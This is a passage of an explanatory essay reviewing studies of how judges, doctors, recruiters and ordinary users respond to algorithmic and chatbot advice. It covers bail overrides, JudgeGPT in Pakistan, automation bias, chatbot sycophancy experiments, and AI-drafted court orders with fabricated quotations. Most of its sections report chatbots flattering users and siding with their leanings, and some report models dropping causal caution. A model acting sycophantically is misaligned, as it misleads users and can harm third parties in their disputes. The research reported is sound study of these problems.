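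Overriding a model well gets harder as the model improves. Suppose a judge catches half of its mistakes. If the model is right 80 per cent of the time, her overrides do more harm than good once she also rejects more than 12.5 per cent of its correct recommendations. If it is right 95 per cent of the time, that threshold falls to about 2.6 per cent.

The threshold of one half assumes that both kinds of mistake are equally bad. If wrongly jailing someone is twice as bad as wrongly releasing someone, overriding a recommendation to jail is worthwhile when the judge has more than a one in three chance of being right. Overriding a recommendation to release would then require a chance of more than two in three. The rule fits awards of money less well, because the arbitrator's figure and the model's can both be wrong. In that case, an override helps if it brings the award closer to the correct amount.

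### Bail judges against the algorithm

American bail decisions allow a better test. A judge decides whether to release a defendant before trial, and in many places the law lets her consider only the risk that the defendant will miss court or commit another crime. Researchers can later check whether released defendants did either.

The best-known evidence for using algorithms comes from Kleinberg and colleagues, who in 2018 trained one on past bail cases and simulated what would have happened if courts had followed it. According to Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, it could have reduced crime, measured mainly as failure to appear in court, by up to 24.7 per cent, or jailing by up to 41.9 per cent, while also reducing racial disparities.

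Kleinberg and colleagues needed to estimate how jailed defendants would have behaved if released. Courts had assigned cases at random to judges who differed in leniency, so the researchers could estimate roughly what defendants jailed by strict judges would have done by looking at similar people whom lenient judges released. For defendants whom even the most lenient judges jailed, they had to try a range of assumptions.

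The judges gave too much weight to the current charge. They tended to release high-risk defendants accused of minor offences and to treat low-risk defendants accused of serious ones as dangerous. They released people with a predicted risk of 75 per cent almost as often as people with a risk of 48 per cent. A model trained only to imitate the judges' decisions also did better than the judges. This suggests that noise caused some of their mistakes, since such a model learns what judges usually do and leaves out much of the variation between them.

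But these results came from a more advanced algorithm than most courts use. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi found only one real criminal-justice tool built with comparable methods, at Pennsylvania's parole board. Ben-Michael and colleagues examined the Public Safety Assessment, a nine-factor score that many courts do use, and found that its recommendations contained more errors than the decisions of judges working alone. It was also needlessly harsh in recommending cash bail. Rambachan, using the same data as Kleinberg and colleagues, estimated that at least 20 per cent of judges made systematic mistakes in predicting misconduct. Replacing judges with an algorithm in the cases where they made such mistakes clearly improved outcomes, but the result of replacing them in all cases depended on how people weigh the harm of jail against the harm of crime.

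### Which judges beat the algorithm

A better algorithm may not produce better decisions if judges override it badly. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) studied such overrides in a large mid-Atlantic city. Judges there rejected 12 per cent of the algorithm's recommendations to release and 54 per cent of its recommendations to detain, according to NBER's *Algorithms, Judicial Discretion, and Pretrial Decisions*.

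A judge might override an algorithm because she is more lenient than its designers, and such an override isn't a prediction error. To separate leniency from skill, Angelova and colleagues compared each judge with the algorithm at the same release rate. If a judge released 70 per cent of defendants, for example, they estimated how much misconduct would have occurred if she had instead released the 70 per cent the algorithm rated safest.

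Ninety per cent of the judges did worse than the algorithm. On average, their overrides raised misconduct by 2.4 percentage points, an increase of 15 per cent. Nearly 70 per cent of judges would have done better by choosing their overrides at random. But the remaining 10 per cent beat the algorithm on both accuracy and fairness.

The better and weaker judges overrode the algorithm about equally often, and for defendants who looked similar on the recorded facts, so a court couldn't identify the better ones by counting overrides. The two groups differed in how they used information the algorithm didn't have. In a survey, the better judges said they gave more weight to mental health, drug problems and defendants' finances, while the weaker judges gave more weight to demographic facts such as race. The weaker judges also overreacted to out-of-state addresses, which predict little. After hearing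 a case in which someone on pretrial release had been arrested for a serious violent offence, they detained more low-risk defendants in unrelated cases.

The better judges were also much less likely to have worked in law enforcement. These comparisons are tentative. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi put the sample at 62 judges, so the better group contained only about six people. The study is good evidence that some people can improve on an algorithm, but weaker evidence about how to recognise or train them.

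Overrides can introduce bias as well as error. Stevenson and Doleac found that Virginia judges who departed from a sentencing tool's advice tended to give Black defendants longer sentences. This is a reason to check who benefits from overrides as well as how often they are right.

### Why risk scores have changed so little

The first randomised field trial of a risk score, covering 1,891 cases, gave judges the Public Safety Assessment in some cases and withheld it in others. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi report that judges who saw it followed its recommendations 70 per cent of the time. Their error rates did not differ significantly from those of judges who didn't see it.

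The judges followed the recommendation 70 per cent of the time, but that overstates their reliance on it, because they would have made many of the same decisions anyway. If the score is no better than the judges, as Ben-Michael and colleagues' comparison suggests, following it every time wouldn't have reduced their errors. A null result like this doesn't show what effect better advice would have.

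Most other studies also found small effects. A review of 22 observational studies found small reductions in jailing and reoffending, but more than half of the studies had a serious risk of bias. In one laboratory experiment, people changed their predictions in only 7 per cent of cases after seeing an algorithm's advice. In Virginia, the sentencing tool's influence declined over time, whereas we would expect it to grow if judges were increasingly deferring to the tool. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi conclude that the evidence so far doesn't show over-reliance.

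Bail judges may also have already been following the prosecutor's advice. In a 1975 study, judges said they considered many factors, but their decisions depended almost entirely on the prosecutor's recommendation. A risk score can have little influence on a judge who still defers to the prosecutor.

Albright's *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* found a much larger effect in a narrower set of cases. Some bail judges received an explicit recommendation in some cases but not in others. Lenient recommendations raised the number of lenient decisions in marginal cases by 30 to 40 per cent. McKay's *Who decides?* (2025) explains that adding a recommendation changed judges' decisions even when the algorithm's risk prediction stayed the same.

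This could be consistent with the field trial, because a large effect on marginal cases can be a small effect overall. Suppose one case in five is marginal, and a recommendation raises lenient decisions in those cases from 50 to 67.5 per cent. If nothing else changes, lenient decisions rise by only 3.5 percentage points across all cases. The trial also measured errors, whereas Albright measured decisions, and a recommendation can change which defendants go free without making the judge right more often.

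Albright suggests that recommendations influence judges partly by reducing the blame they face for mistakes. If a released defendant commits a crime, the judge can point out that the algorithm recommended release. Judges' behaviour around elections fits this explanation. *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2024) finds that judges up for re-election were much more likely to follow recommendations to detain high-risk defendants just before the vote. Their behaviour returned to normal shortly afterwards, and misconduct rates barely changed. The judges seem to have been responding to the political risk of releasing someone, since the algorithm was no more informative before an election than after it.

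An arbitrator might also find it safer to follow the figure a model suggests than to defend a different one. That would be automation bias with a sensible motive, and warning the arbitrator about the model's mistakes would do little to change that behaviour.

### Why a draft may be harder to reject than a score

The reassuring evidence about over-reliance comes from tools that give the judge a number or a short recommendation. A judge who disagrees with a risk score only has to choose a different option, but rejecting a drafted ruling means writing another one. If checking and signing the draft takes twenty minutes and replacing it takes three hours, a mild doubt may not be enough to make her start again.

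A draft also influences more of the decision than a risk score, which leaves the judge to work out for herself which witness to believe and which precedent matters. A draft includes answers to those questions, and a judge who corrects its conclusion may still accept its account of the facts.

Fluency can make advice more persuasive too. Okumura (2026), in *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution*, points out that a language model's explanations make its advice seem more credible, and that the model writes in the same voice about every subject. A human clerk might sound hesitant about an unfamiliar area of law, but a model may give the judge no such warning. Earlier research on aviation, medicine and the military found that people are especially likely to skip checks when they are busy. Courts often buy drafting tools because their judges are overworked, so the judges who most need help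 may be especially likely to leave the drafts unchecked.

A request for practical advice can lead a model to omit a warning it would otherwise give. Okumura gave four high-performing models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google six business scenarios in which two things were correlated but the evidence was too weak to show that one caused the other. When the prompt asked for academic scrutiny, the models declined to infer a cause in 91.7 to 100 per cent of responses, depending on the model. When it asked for practical advice, they declined in only 6.7 to 18.3 per cent. Asking them to reconsider the causal relationships restored the caution in 71.4 to 100 per cent of cases.

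The café's claim for lost sales raises the same kind of question. Sales may have fallen during the three weeks because the counter was late or because of roadworks outside. Okumura didn't test legal disputes, but the results suggest that an arbitrator who asks a model for a figure may get a confident one even if the sales records don't prove much. The arbitrator may learn this by asking the model what the records prove instead.

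Drafts give the reader more to check than scores do. A judge can't tell from a score of six out of ten whether someone entered the wrong criminal record, but she can catch a draft's error about an email if she reads both carefully. The risk-score studies can't show how carefully judges would read them.

### JudgeGPT in Pakistan's trial courts

In *Courts of Tomorrow*, Mehmood, Goessmann and Ash (2026) report a large trial that gave working judges a language model. They worked with Pakistan's judiciary to build JudgeGPT, a chatbot that uses OpenAI's GPT-4 models. It searches about 129,000 Pakistani rulings and statutes and cites the passages it finds. The trial enrolled 1,559 trial judges, around half of those in the country.

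The researchers randomly assigned 1,197 judges to receive JudgeGPT and a course on using it for judicial work, which covered false citations and how to check answers. Another 180 received JudgeGPT and a general course on law and technology. The remaining 182 took only the general course.

Judges who had access to JudgeGPT but weren't trained to use it made little use of it. Those who took the general course sent about 25 prompts each, compared with about 212 for those who learned to use JudgeGPT. Only a quarter of the judges had been familiar with language models beforehand, so if a court bought such a tool and offered no training, the first problem would probably be that judges rarely used it.

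Districts where more judges had the tool and the specific training also resolved more cases. At the median level of exposure, about a fifth of judges had both, and the increase was 1,848 cases a year, or 6.3 per cent. Treated judges didn't report working longer hours.

That effect is surprisingly large. If the whole increase came from the treated fifth, and they had ordinary caseloads, each of them would have had to resolve about 32 per cent more cases. The district comparison is also less reliable than the comparison between individual judges, because judges volunteered for the programme, so a district's exposure depended partly on how many of its judges signed up, and because the court records cover only one year after the training began. Mehmood and colleagues found similar results when they excluded each region in turn, so one unusual region is less likely to explain the increase.

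The quality of the decisions is harder to judge. Appeals per resolved case didn't rise and may have fallen slightly. But many people can't afford to appeal, and a wrong ruling that nobody challenges looks the same in these records as a correct one. Reversals by higher courts would be more informative, but they may take years.

The researchers also had a GPT model compare rulings that each judge wrote before and after the training. It rated the later ruling better in about 59 per cent of comparisons for judges with JudgeGPT and specific training, and 42 per cent for judges without the tool. This result needs some caution because models can rate text from related models too highly, and JudgeGPT runs on GPT-4. Two Pakistani lawyers, taken together, agreed with the model's ratings 70.6 per cent of the time, close to the 73 per cent rate at which they agreed with each other. This makes the measure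 more credible, but it only assesses the quality of the written ruling, not whether the right side won.

In nearly 60 per cent of the prompts in the chat logs, judges asked for information, such as an explanation of a legal concept. In about a fifth, the judge had apparently already reached a conclusion and wanted help writing or editing the text. In another fifth, judges asked the model to do something closer to judging, such as assess what the right decision was, supply the reasoning or write an order with little input from the judge.

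These are shares of prompts, so they don't show how many cases the model influenced. One request for "the right decision" could influence a case more than twenty requests to improve the grammar. According to *Pakistani judges give their verdict on JudgeGPT* (2026), training reduced the proportion of inappropriate delegation. Ash, one of the researchers, told the publication that courts need technological safeguards but should also "encourage the judges not to rely on it too much".

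The trial doesn't measure automation bias or show whether the judges followed that advice when it mattered, because nobody gave them answers known to be wrong and counted how many they caught. It does provide fairly good evidence that a language model can help judges work faster.

### Doctors who ignored good advice and followed bad advice

Two medical trials come closer to measuring the two faults. In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (2024), Goh, Gallo and colleagues gave 50 American doctors an hour to work through up to six written cases. All the doctors could use their usual reference sources, and half could also use GPT-4. Experts who didn't know which group a doctor was in scored the answers.

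The doctors' median score was 76 per cent with GPT-4 and 74 per cent without it. This difference could easily be due to chance, because the trial was too small to rule out anything from a loss of 4 points to a gain of 8. GPT-4 working alone scored 92 per cent, so the doctors got little or no benefit from a tool that was better at the task than they were.

Goh and colleagues suggested that the doctors may have prompted the model badly, stuck to their first ideas or dismissed correct suggestions that contradicted them. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* points out that the trial tested none of these explanations. They would also call for different responses, since practice with the model would help doctors who prompt it badly but might not help those who reject a correct diagnosis because they distrust it.

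The 92 per cent score doesn't show that GPT-4 should replace doctors. Somebody had already examined the patients, chosen the relevant findings and written them up, which is a large part of a doctor's work. Legal experiments that give a model an agreed set of facts also leave out the work of establishing those facts.

Ihsan Ayyub Qazi and colleagues tested for the opposite fault in *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*. Their registered protocol, *Trust or Verify?*, lists 50 doctors, who first completed training on what language models can do, how to prompt them and how to evaluate their answers. Half then received correct ChatGPT suggestions on six cases. The other half received suggestions on the same cases, but the researchers had put errors into three of them. The doctors were free to skip or reject any suggestion.

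According to the healthcare newsletter AI-Rx, the doctors who received some wrong suggestions scored 73.3 per cent on average, compared with 84.9 per cent for the others. These averages differ by 11.6 points, but the newsletter gives the reduction as 14, which may include a statistical adjustment. If the whole 11.6-point difference came from the three cases with wrong advice, scores on those cases were about 23 points lower.

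Some of that gap may reflect the benefit of correct advice rather than automation bias. Both groups received advice, so the doctors given wrong suggestions also missed three correct ones that helped their colleagues. Suppose a doctor would score 75 per cent on a case with no advice, 90 with correct advice and 65 with wrong advice. The trial would show a gap of 25 points on that case, but the wrong advice would have lowered the doctor's score by only 10. A third group with no advice would have separated the two effects.

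The results are still worrying because these doctors had recently learned to evaluate model answers and were free to ignore them. AI-Rx calls automation bias a "neurobiology problem", but a trial that scores diagnoses can't show that. The doctors may have found the wrong suggestions plausible.

The trials used different doctors and cases, but both results can be true. The important thing to measure is how well people distinguish good advice from bad, and we can't tell this from their general level of trust. Suppose a doctor and a model disagree on 100 yes-or-no cases, and the model is right in 80. If the doctor follows the model 40 per cent of the time, both when it is right and when it is wrong, she correctly accepts its answer in 32 cases and correctly keeps her own in 12, so she gets 44 right. She also rejects 48 good suggestions and accepts 8 bad ones, so she shows both faults. If she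 trusted the model more but judged its advice no better, she would accept more good suggestions and more bad ones.

### Recruiters who never see the people they reject

Hiring managers have a similar record to bail judges. Hoffman, Kahn and Li found in 2018 that managers who often overrode hiring recommendations ended up with worse hires, according to Angelova and colleagues. Some of these managers may have had unusual vacancies to fill, which could explain both the frequent overrides and the worse hires. The pattern therefore doesn't show that each override was a mistake, but it gives little support to managers who think they can spot talent a test has missed.

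Relying too little on AI advice is harmful only when the advice is good. If software underrates applicants from one group, a manager who follows every recommendation reproduces the full bias. Overriding the software for applicants from that group could help, even if the same manager's other overrides did harm. But managers need to know about the bias first, and someone who fills three vacancies a year is unlikely to discover it from experience.

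Recruiters are even less likely to discover bad advice because they never see how rejected applicants would have performed. A manager soon notices if the advice she followed led her to hire someone unsuitable, but not if it led her to reject someone excellent. The employers who let pymetrics' games screen out applicants had this problem on a large scale. Bail judges also learn only from the defendants they release.

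It is hard to know when to trust advice without feedback. In an experiment by Dressel and Farid, ordinary people predicted reoffending relatively well compared with an algorithm. After each prediction, the researchers told them whether they had been right. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi think this feedback probably explains why the participants did well, since people did considerably worse in later studies without it. Judges rarely get such immediate feedback.

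### When a person and a machine do better together

People who get advice from a machine can perform better than they would alone but still worse than the machine. Green and Chen found this when participants predicted defendants' behaviour, in an experiment that Dyevre and Shahvaroughi also review. The table compares the results.

| Study | Person with advice compared with person alone | Person with advice compared with machine alone |
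|---|---|---|
| Green and Chen, predictions about defendants | More accurate | Less accurate |
| Goh and colleagues, written medical cases | About the same (76% and 74%) | Worse (76% and 92%) |
| Field trial of the Public Safety Assessment | No significant difference in errors | Probably better, since judges alone beat the score |
| Angelova and colleagues, bail overrides | Not measured | Worse for 90% of judges, better for 10% |

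Some of these differences are due to the task. Human judgement is most likely to help when the person has relevant information that the machine lacks. The best bail judges seem to have had such information and used it well, while the doctors in Goh and colleagues' trial read the same written cases as GPT-4. But extra information only helps people who can tell which parts of it matter, and most of the bail judges could not.

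The form of the advice also matters. Albright found that an explicit recommendation changed decisions even when the risk prediction stayed the same, so a tool that recommends a decision can influence a judge more than one that only describes the risk. A complete draft decision may have even more influence, but nobody has directly compared a score, a recommendation and a draft on the same court cases.

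Arbitrators who use models to draft awards have few of these advantages. They may never learn whether an award was correct, they receive advice in the form that takes the most work to reject, and in a documents-only case they have read the same file as the model. An arbitrator who rejected the draft whenever a bargain looked strange could easily make the award worse, because in Arbel and Hoffman's experiment, models predicted even idiosyncratic terms better than every group of human readers. She would have a better reason to override the draft if she asked the joiner why he had accepted such a tight deadline, and his answer explained something that wasn't in the file.

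## How people respond when they ask a chatbot for a verdict or advice

People also ask chatbots about their own decisions, such as whether to leave a job, who is right in a quarrel or whether to see a doctor. Someone who simply does what the chatbot suggests has delegated the decision, and nobody else has to review the result.

Like professionals, these users risk automation bias. They also face sycophancy, a model's tendency to flatter users, agree with them or argue for what they already think. For example, if a café owner already wants to withhold the joiner's money, the chatbot may agree with her and supply better arguments than her own.

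### Asking for an answer or for help finding one

Cheng, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs as Oracles*, distinguished between asking a chatbot to make a personal judgement, which they call using the model as an oracle, and asking it for help in making one. Someone who asks whether a manager's criticism was unfair is using the model as an oracle, while someone who asks what might make the criticism fair or unfair is asking for help. In two public collections of chatbot conversations, people used the model as an oracle in over 90 per cent of personal requests to interpret a situation or judge someone's conduct. Requests about what to do were split about evenly between the two kinds.

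The researchers also analysed 140,834 messages that 52 Americans had sent to ChatGPT or Claude between December 2022 and August 2026. The proportion of oracle requests rose steadily over the period. The participants hadn't noticed how often they made these requests, and only 12 of the 52 correctly named the kind of request they made most often. The sample was small and included only regular users, so the trend may not hold for everyone.

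People seem to ask machines for answers more readily than they ask other people. In an experiment, 520 participants discussed a personal decision with either a chatbot or someone they believed was another participant. Requests for an answer, called oracle requests, made up 20.0 per cent of messages to the chatbot and 11.1 per cent of messages to the supposed person. The supposed person was a model playing a human, so its style of reply may explain part of the difference.

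Over three weeks, people whose chatbot either flattered or challenged them made slightly more oracle requests than people whose chatbot was balanced (about 5.5 per cent of messages, compared with 4.4). Telling a model that the user wanted to work things out alone made it give fewer direct answers. But when the researchers retrained models to answer less directly, people preferred the original answers, even though they thought the new ones would better help them form their own view. A company that trains its chatbot on users' immediate ratings will therefore tend to get one that gives verdicts.

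All this concerns what people ask for. Someone who asks a chatbot whether to resign can still ignore the answer, so to find out whether advice changes decisions, researchers have to observe what people decide.

### Flattering advice that brought choices closer together

*AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (Conlon and Schwardmann, 2026) studied this with 1,510 American adults and 30 tasks. The tasks included sharing $3 with a stranger, investing money, estimating a tax bill and deciding how many tedious counting jobs to take on. In most tasks, participants' choices affected their earnings.

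Each participant did ten tasks. In each one, they read about a decision and said which way they were leaning. They then either decided without a chat or first talked to a chatbot for up to four minutes. The baseline chatbot was meant to resemble ChatGPT. A more sycophantic version had an extra instruction to help participants feel confident in their leaning. Both ran on GPT-4o or GPT-5.2.

The baseline chatbot was clearly sycophantic. It gave 63 per cent more arguments for the user's leaning than against it, and on every task it tended to agree and to flatter. To see whether this pushed people further in the direction they already favoured, Conlon and Schwardmann measured

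gap = average choice of people leaning up − average choice of people leaning down

in standard deviations of the choices made without a chat. "Up" means towards the higher option, such as giving the stranger more.

| | No chat | Baseline chatbot | More sycophantic chatbot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arguments that supported the user's leaning | – | 62% | 77% |
| Gap between the two groups' choices | 1.03 | 0.81 | 1.00 |

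With the baseline chatbot, people leaning up chose 0.11 lower and people leaning down chose 0.10 higher, so the gap between them shrank by 0.22, or about a fifth. With the more sycophantic chatbot, the gap was roughly the same as without a chat. Conlon and Schwardmann also asked 249 researchers to predict the baseline result, and 82 per cent expected the gap to grow. Only six correctly expected both that an ordinary chatbot would narrow the gap and that sycophancy itself would widen it.

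This is probably because a chatbot can favour someone's side and still mention a point they had overlooked. When one participant was leaning towards committing to more counting jobs, the chatbot said that this could boost earnings but warned that repetitive tasks can feel longer than expected. A person who leans one way has probably thought less about the reasons against it, so one new objection may influence them more than several familiar arguments in favour.

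### Correction or conformity

A smaller gap between people's choices isn't necessarily an improvement. Suppose two people have $100 each, and one plans to save $70 and the other $30. After talking to a chatbot, they choose $65 and $35, so the gap shrinks by $10. If $50 is the best amount for anyone in their position, both have corrected part of a mistake. But if one cares more about the future than the other, $70 and $30 may have been right for them, and both have moved towards a common answer that suits neither.

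Seven of the 30 tasks had a correct answer, which makes it possible to tell the two explanations apart. On those tasks, people who used the baseline chatbot made errors 0.12 standard deviations smaller, which supports correction. It also counts against the idea that the conversation simply made choices more random, since that would tend to make answers worse. If flattery had backfired by making people suspicious of their own view, more flattery should have narrowed the gap further, but it did the opposite. Extra thinking time doesn't explain the result well either, because the gap didn't shrink more on tasks where people took longer.

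The evidence is much weaker for the other 23 tasks. People became more certain they had chosen well, which Conlon and Schwardmann take as a sign of learning. However, the more sycophantic chatbot raised certainty even more, although it seemed to reduce errors by less on the tasks with correct answers, so certainty is a poor sign of a better choice. On questions of taste or morality, the chatbot may have reminded people of considerations they cared about, or it may have drawn them towards a conventional answer. If it drew them towards a conventional answer, millions of people consulting similar chatbots would make more similar choices and mistakes.

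### Trusted advisers and unchanged donations

People's trust in an adviser is also a poor predictor of its influence on them. In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations*, Maier, Wong and colleagues (2026) entered participants in a lottery for £97 and asked how much of the prize they would give to the Against Malaria Foundation if they won. Before answering, some discussed the decision in a live text chat with GPT-5.5, some did so with another participant, and the rest had no discussion.

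Participants rated the model as much more trustworthy than the human advisers, by about 0.9 standard deviations, and as more rational and convincing. They also rated it as more sycophantic, and the transcripts show that it endorsed what the participant wanted to do in 87 per cent of conversations, compared with 47 per cent for the human advisers. Yet average donations did not differ significantly. They were £25.80 after talking to the model, £28.30 after talking to a person and £30.40 with no advice.

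The model may still have affected donations. They were £4.60 lower on average with its advice than with no advice, with a standard error of about £2.90, so the true effect could plausibly be anything from a £10 cut to a £1 increase. A £10 cut would be a third of the average donation.

An average can also stay the same when people change in opposite directions. In Conlon and Schwardmann's experiment, the two groups moved towards each other by almost the same amount, so the average choice hardly changed. If the model made generous people give less and others give more, Maier and colleagues' averages would look much as they do. They can't check this against the people who got no advice, because they didn't ask that group for an initial figure.

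The model and the human advisers probably had similar effects because they gave similar advice. When they suggested an amount, the model's average was £36.70 and the human advisers' was £35.90. But when the researchers asked the model to make the decision itself, it gave the charity the full £97 all 20 times. It seems to have adapted its advice to the person it was talking to. Tests of the verdicts a model gives alone, such as those on court cases, may therefore be a poor guide to what it tells someone who already has a preference.

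### Advice that changes what people say

Stated opinions seem easier to influence. For *ChatGPT's inconsistent moral advice influences users' judgment*, Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl (2023) asked ChatGPT two weeks after its release whether it is right to sacrifice one person to save five. Its answers sometimes supported the sacrifice and sometimes opposed it, depending on how the question was worded. Participants read one of these answers before judging a case in which a runaway trolley will kill five people. In one version they could switch it to a track where it would kill one person, and in the other they could push a large stranger in front of it.

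The advice shifted participants' judgements in both versions, and it reversed the majority view on pushing the stranger. The effect was almost the same whether participants were told the advice came from ChatGPT or from a moral adviser. Yet 80 per cent said they would have made the same judgement without the advice.

Krügel and colleagues analysed only the 767 participants, out of 1,851, who correctly recalled both the advice and its source. They had planned this exclusion in advance, but it removed many people who barely read the advice, so the effect on ordinary users is probably smaller. Ikeda's follow-up study, *Inconsistent advice by ChatGPT influences decision making in various areas* (2024), had 1,925 participants. ChatGPT's advice influenced decisions about as much as expert advice did, but some decisions didn't change, particularly those based on negative emotions.

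Sycophancy in personal conflicts may do more harm, because it can also hurt the other person. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which 800 people discussed a real conflict from their past with a chatbot that either took their side or didn't. Those with the sycophantic chatbot rated themselves about 25 per cent more in the right and were about 10 per cent less willing to apologise or otherwise make amends. In two further experiments with invented conflicts, sycophantic replies reduced this willingness by 28 and 21 per cent. Telling participants that a reply came from a person instead of a machine made no significant difference.

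These are statements of intention, and nobody checked who apologised. Some people who say they won't apologise may still do so to avoid losing a friend.

### Why the comparison group matters

The findings conflict less than they seem to, because the researchers measured different things and compared chatbot users with different groups.

| Study | What it measured | Compared with | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
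| Conlon and Schwardmann | Choices, mostly for real money | No chat | Opposing groups moved closer |
| Maier and colleagues | Trust in the adviser | A human adviser | More trust in the model |
| Maier and colleagues | Division of a real lottery prize | A human adviser or none | No significant difference |
| Krügel and colleagues | Stated moral judgements | The opposite advice | Judgements followed the advice |
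| Cheng and colleagues | Stated willingness to make amends | A chatbot that wasn't sycophantic | Less willing |

Krügel and colleagues did not include a group that received no advice, which makes the influence of the advice look larger. If half of people would approve of the sacrifice without advice, and advice for it raises approval to 60 per cent while advice against it lowers approval to 40 per cent, the two groups differ by 20 points, although each piece of advice moved opinion by only 10.

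The choice of comparison matters even more for sycophancy. In Conlon and Schwardmann's experiment, the gap was 0.18 standard deviations wider with the more sycophantic chatbot than with the baseline one, but neither chatbot drove people further apart than deciding without a chat. Testing only the two chatbots would have correctly shown that sycophancy drives people apart, but it would not have shown how either chatbot compared with deciding without a chat.

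Cheng and colleagues provide good evidence that a sycophantic chatbot makes people less willing to apologise than one that challenges them. But they had no group that decided without a chatbot, so their results don't show that consulting an ordinary chatbot is worse than consulting nobody. People who brood alone can also convince themselves they're right. The worry about ordinary chatbots is still serious, because the sycophantic chatbot in the study endorsed users' actions about as often as leading commercial models did.

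Different comparisons may also explain why the two studies had different findings about what users like. Cheng and colleagues' participants preferred the sycophantic chatbot to one that didn't take their side, while Conlon and Schwardmann's participants found the more sycophantic chatbot slightly less useful and less enjoyable than one that already flattered them. People may like a chatbot to agree with them, but only up to a point. All 54 other models that Conlon and Schwardmann tested favoured whatever the user was leaning towards, but they had not become significantly more sycophantic since 2024.

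The subject of the advice may also matter. A tax estimate has little bearing on a person's self-image, and Conlon and Schwardmann accept that sycophancy may have stronger effects where identity or pride is involved. Nobody has yet compared paid choices with stated intentions in the same personal conflict, so it is unclear how much of the difference comes from the subject and how much from the measure.

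### What the user leaves out

Quarrels also differ from Conlon and Schwardmann's tasks in the information the chatbot receives. Their participants normally opened with the same description of the task whichever way they leaned, so the chatbot could point out what either side had missed. In a quarrel, each person tells a different story. If the café owner described the three-week delay but forgot that she had changed the drawings twice, even a fair chatbot couldn't bring up those changes.

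A chatbot that hears one side has half the evidence, and it should be less sure for that reason. Suppose the person asking is mainly at fault in half of all quarrels, and people who are at fault admit the damaging fact 40 per cent of the time. If an account contains nothing damaging, the chance that its author is still at fault is

(0.5 × 0.6) / (0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 1) = 37.5%

A chatbot that accepted each person's account as true would tell all these people they were right, and would be wrong more than a third of the time even if it flattered no one. The joiner could consult the same chatbot and be told that he was right too, which would give both sides less reason to settle.

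Human advisers often hear only one side as well. Cheng and colleagues gave 11 models posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly, using only posts where the forum had judged the poster to be in the wrong. The models sided with the poster in 51 per cent of cases. The forum had relied on the same one-sided accounts, so missing evidence can't explain why the models were more lenient. However, because of how the posts were selected, the forum's rate of siding with the poster was zero by design. Maier and colleagues add that Reddit users tend to be argumentative. Their own comparison with ordinary people still found the model more sycophantic, though it concerned a donation and not a quarrel.

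When a chatbot hears only one side of a dispute, sycophancy makes the other side harder to recover. An earlier version of the conflict study, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025), reports that the sycophantic chatbot was less likely to mention the other person or consider their point of view. A chatbot could ask the café owner what the joiner would say about the delay, which might remind the owner of the drawings. Arbitration deals with the problem better, because the joiner submits his own statement.

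Medical questions have a similar problem even though the patient has no opponent. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) gave 1,298 people in the UK written descriptions of symptoms. They asked each person what might be wrong and what care the patient needed, from staying at home to calling an ambulance. Some participants had to use one of three language models, while the others used whatever they normally would, mostly search engines and trusted health websites.

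When the researchers gave the models the full descriptions, the models identified a relevant condition 94.9 per cent of the time, but the right level of care only 56.3 per cent of the time. People using the models identified a relevant condition less than 34.5 per cent of the time, which was worse than people using their normal sources. The model users chose the right level of care less than 44.2 per cent of the time, about as often as the other group.

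In conversation, the models mentioned a relevant condition only 66 to 73 per cent of the time, partly because users left out symptoms. In a sample of 30 conversations, 16 began with an incomplete description. Users then did little better than if they had picked from the models' suggestions at random. About 34 per cent of the suggested conditions were correct, compared with 39 per cent of those the users finally listed.

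The models were also unreliable. Two people described the symptoms of a bleed around the brain in very similar words. One was correctly advised to get emergency care, and the other was advised to lie down in a dark room.

These models date from 2024, and newer ones may be better at questioning patients, which doctors do because patients often don't know which symptoms matter. Higher scores on medical exams wouldn't show this improvement, since exam questions already contain the important facts. Tests with simulated patients wouldn't show it either. When Bean and colleagues replaced the participants with simulated patients, the simulated patients named a relevant condition 60.7 per cent of the time, far more often than the real people did.

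## Can human review and appeal correct a model's mistakes?

When someone takes a chatbot's advice about a headache or a quarrel, nobody else checks it. Courts and arbitration services promise more protection because a judge or arbitrator reviews the model's output before it binds anyone.

Suppose the draft award in the café's case states that the café changed the drawings once, but the emails show that it changed them twice. To correct the mistake, the arbitrator needs time to read closely and access to the emails as well as the model's summary. She needs the skill to see that a second change could excuse the delay. She must also be free to depart from the draft and have a reason to make the effort. If she lacks any of these, the mistake will probably end up in the final award.

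### Two American orders that nobody checked properly

Two federal judges, Henry Wingate in Mississippi and Julien Neals in New Jersey, had to withdraw error-filled orders in 2025. Between them, the orders misquoted state law, named people who weren't in the case and attributed fake quotations to defendants, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Grassley Releases Judges' Responses Owning Up to AI Use*. Wingate said a law clerk had used Perplexity, an AI search tool, to pull together information from the case file. His court published an early draft without the usual review by several lawyers, according to the ABA Journal's *2 federal judges reveal AI use by staff members*. Neals told the committee's chairman, Charles Grassley, that an intern had used ChatGPT without permission and against his chambers' policy, FedScoop reported.

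These errors weren't hard to spot, since anyone who compared the orders with the files would have noticed a named party who wasn't in the case. Both judges had the evidence, skill and authority to correct a draft. Both offices also had rules that should have stopped the orders, but the people involved didn't follow them.

Wingate now requires a second independent review of every draft, with a printed copy of each case it cites. Neals has banned clerks and interns from drafting with AI and added more levels of review. Printing the cases should catch invented ones but, like Learned Hand's citation check, it won't catch errors in weighing the evidence.

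### What explanations do to trust in wrong answers

A reviewer who can't check an answer directly has to rely on the reasons the model gives. Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, tested how well this works. They asked high-school graduates to judge whether an AI's answers were correct on maths, physics and chemistry problems that few of them could solve. Each person saw four right answers and four wrong ones, and earned 25 cents for every correct judgement. Each of the five groups of 25 people saw a different kind of explanation.

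| What people saw with the answer | Accepted right answers | Accepted wrong answers | Judgements that were correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60.4% | 54.2% | 53.8% |
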